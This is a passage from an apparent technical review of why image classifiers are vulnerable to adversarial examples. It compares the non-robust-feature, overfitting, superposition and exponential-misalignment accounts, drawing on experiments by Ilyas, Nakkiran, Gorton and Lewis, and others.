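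If non-robust features explain transfer, networks that learn more from the perturbed images should also be easier to fool with the original classifier's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues found this relationship across five architectures trained on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result connects transfer to learnable patterns more directly than the 2014 agreement test did.

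They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that vulnerability comes more from the data than from the training method. Gao, Lu and colleagues dispute this in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network* (2024). They cite later work in which networks trained on robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. In their view, a non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one, and networks are fragile because they base their decisions on the fragment.

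Non-robust features are compatible with the linear account. They explain which directions a model responds to, and near-linearity explains why many small changes along such a direction add up. They conflict with the overfitting account because they are useful for prediction, so regularisation that only stops a model from fitting chance patterns in the training data would not remove them.

### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

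Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples without such features also exist. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that makes the target predict a chosen wrong class while the other ten still predict the true class. Each step of the search lowers the sum of the target's loss for the wrong class and the ten networks' average loss for the true class.

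He then tested the results on a newly trained network that he had not used in the attack, and repeated the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

| Attack | Fools the target | Transfers to a new network | Test accuracy after training on the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
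| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are below chance because the network learned to predict the wrong labels from the visible content. Even with PGD under the max norm, the network followed the visible content more often (40.4%) than the perturbations (23.7%). The strength of the effect that Ilyas and colleagues found therefore depends on the attack and its settings.

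Nearly every image therefore has adversarial examples of both kinds close by, and a standard attack tends to find ones that transfer. The non-transferable kind does little to support the overfitting account, because all eleven networks had learned from the same photographs. The attack that found these examples had to avoid any weakness the networks shared, including accidents of the training set that they had all fitted in the same way. The weaknesses it used instead may have come largely from the networks' different random starting weights, like the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied.

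Nakkiran's other example is much better evidence for the overfitting account. The images are all black or all white apart from faint pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a linear classifier can withstand max-norm changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

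In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, and said they had never claimed that all of them come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between models, and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. This strengthens the link between whether examples transfer and whether a network can learn something useful from them.

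### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial examples come at least partly from superposition. A layer with 20 dimensions can represent 20 features along perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature also activates others a little.

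For example, suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary input that fully activates two of them adds 0.2 to the feature's apparent strength, an amount the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 adds 1. As in the linear account, many small effects add up to a large one, but here they come from internal features instead of pixels.

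Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer leads a model to store more of them per dimension, that is, in greater superposition. Across 30 models, with each feature appearing in between 10% and 100% of inputs, vulnerability to small L2 changes rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse by training models adversarially, which reduced the number of features per dimension. Some of these models were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number.

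Gorton and Lewis had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so there they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with four levels of robustness. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from a small number of active features, and should be less accurate when more features overlap. Its error was lower for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because the activity of a network that responded to fewer patterns in each image would also be easier to rebuild, however much its features overlapped.

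They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. Clean images activated 126 on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. The PGD count is consistent with an attack that works by activating many interfering features. FGSM barely changed the count, so an attack can reach this stage without activating many more features, although FGSM is also the weaker attack.

Superposition explains transfer only if different models arrange their features in similar ways. In synthetic tasks, Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements became more similar. Correlations in the data limit which arrangements a model can learn, so models trained on similar data tend to have similar interference patterns and therefore similar weaknesses.

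Overfitting is not necessary for this, because packing in more features can benefit a model even when its training data contain no errors. Stevinson and colleagues also report that weight decay alone can compress a network's internal representation enough to cause superposition and the resulting vulnerability. If so, this form of regularisation could make some networks easier to fool.

### Exponential misalignment

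The theory in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* concerns the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For CIFAR-10, this set contains every possible image, including meaningless ones, that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. The researchers sampled the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence.

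They measured how many dimensions the samples occupied with the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives a ratio of 10.

| Model | Possible dimensions | Images the model assigns to a class | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
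| Most robust networks tested, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, which matches images to text | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, the ratio was about the same for a line of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to almost any image. In a simple model, each direction in which the set does not extend adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. For images with 3,072 pixel values, those directions add about 510 to the squared distance if the set has 10 dimensions, but 2 if it has 3,060. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, and these sets lay further from random images.

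Some of this correlation may come from the sampling method. If noise needs only a slight change before a network classifies it confidently, the resulting samples are still mostly noise and so vary in nearly every direction. The dimension and the distance would then partly measure the same thing.

The findings fit the linear account better than the paper suggests. The paper criticises that account because multi-step attacks work better than FGSM. But a linear classifier is a simple case of what the paper measures, because it confidently assigns every input far enough to one side of its boundary to the same class. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar point about linear units responding to unfamiliar inputs. The measurements don't identify the fitting of accidental patterns in the training data as the cause, but they are compatible with a looser version of the overfitting account, in which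 training does too little to constrain how the model treats inputs unlike that data.

High dimensionality ensures that each network confidently misclassifies some input near every image. This allows transfer but doesn't explain why one perturbation should fool two networks, since their nearest errors could lie in different directions.

### Overfitting to a shared dataset

Overfitting could also explain transfer, because models trained on the same images could fit the same noise. The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues contains a mechanism for this. If several classifiers have fitted the same mislabelled photograph, an attacker can fool all of them by moving an input onto that photograph. This could explain some of the transfer in Nakkiran's experiments, where the networks shared a training set.

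Overfitting to the same training data can't account for transfer between models trained on separate data. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on different halves of MNIST. The networks shared few mistakes when the perturbations were only just large enough to fool the first network, but many when the perturbations were larger. Demontis and colleagues also trained the target and the surrogate on separate data. In the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the original classifier and the new network learned from the same photographs, but they were tested on new images, which chance patterns in a training set can't help to classify.

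A defender of the overfitting account could reply that separate samples from one collection still share quirks, such as the way people photographed or cropped each kind of object. A model that relies on these quirks may well fail on images from elsewhere. But they also predict the class of new images from the same collection, including the test set, so learning them isn't overfitting in the sense of fitting accidents of the training data. Choosing regularisation for the best test accuracy would tend to preserve the model's reliance on them.

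Boundary tilting might also let the overfitting account explain transfer, because models trained on separate samples can tilt along the same low-variance directions. But if noise determines the tilt, each model tilts along a different combination of those directions. With k equally available directions, the cosine between two such tilts typically has a magnitude of about 1/√k and is as likely to be negative as positive. A tilt that improves accuracy, by contrast, follows a real pattern in the data, so other well-trained models should learn it too, and adversarial examples that exploit it should transfer.
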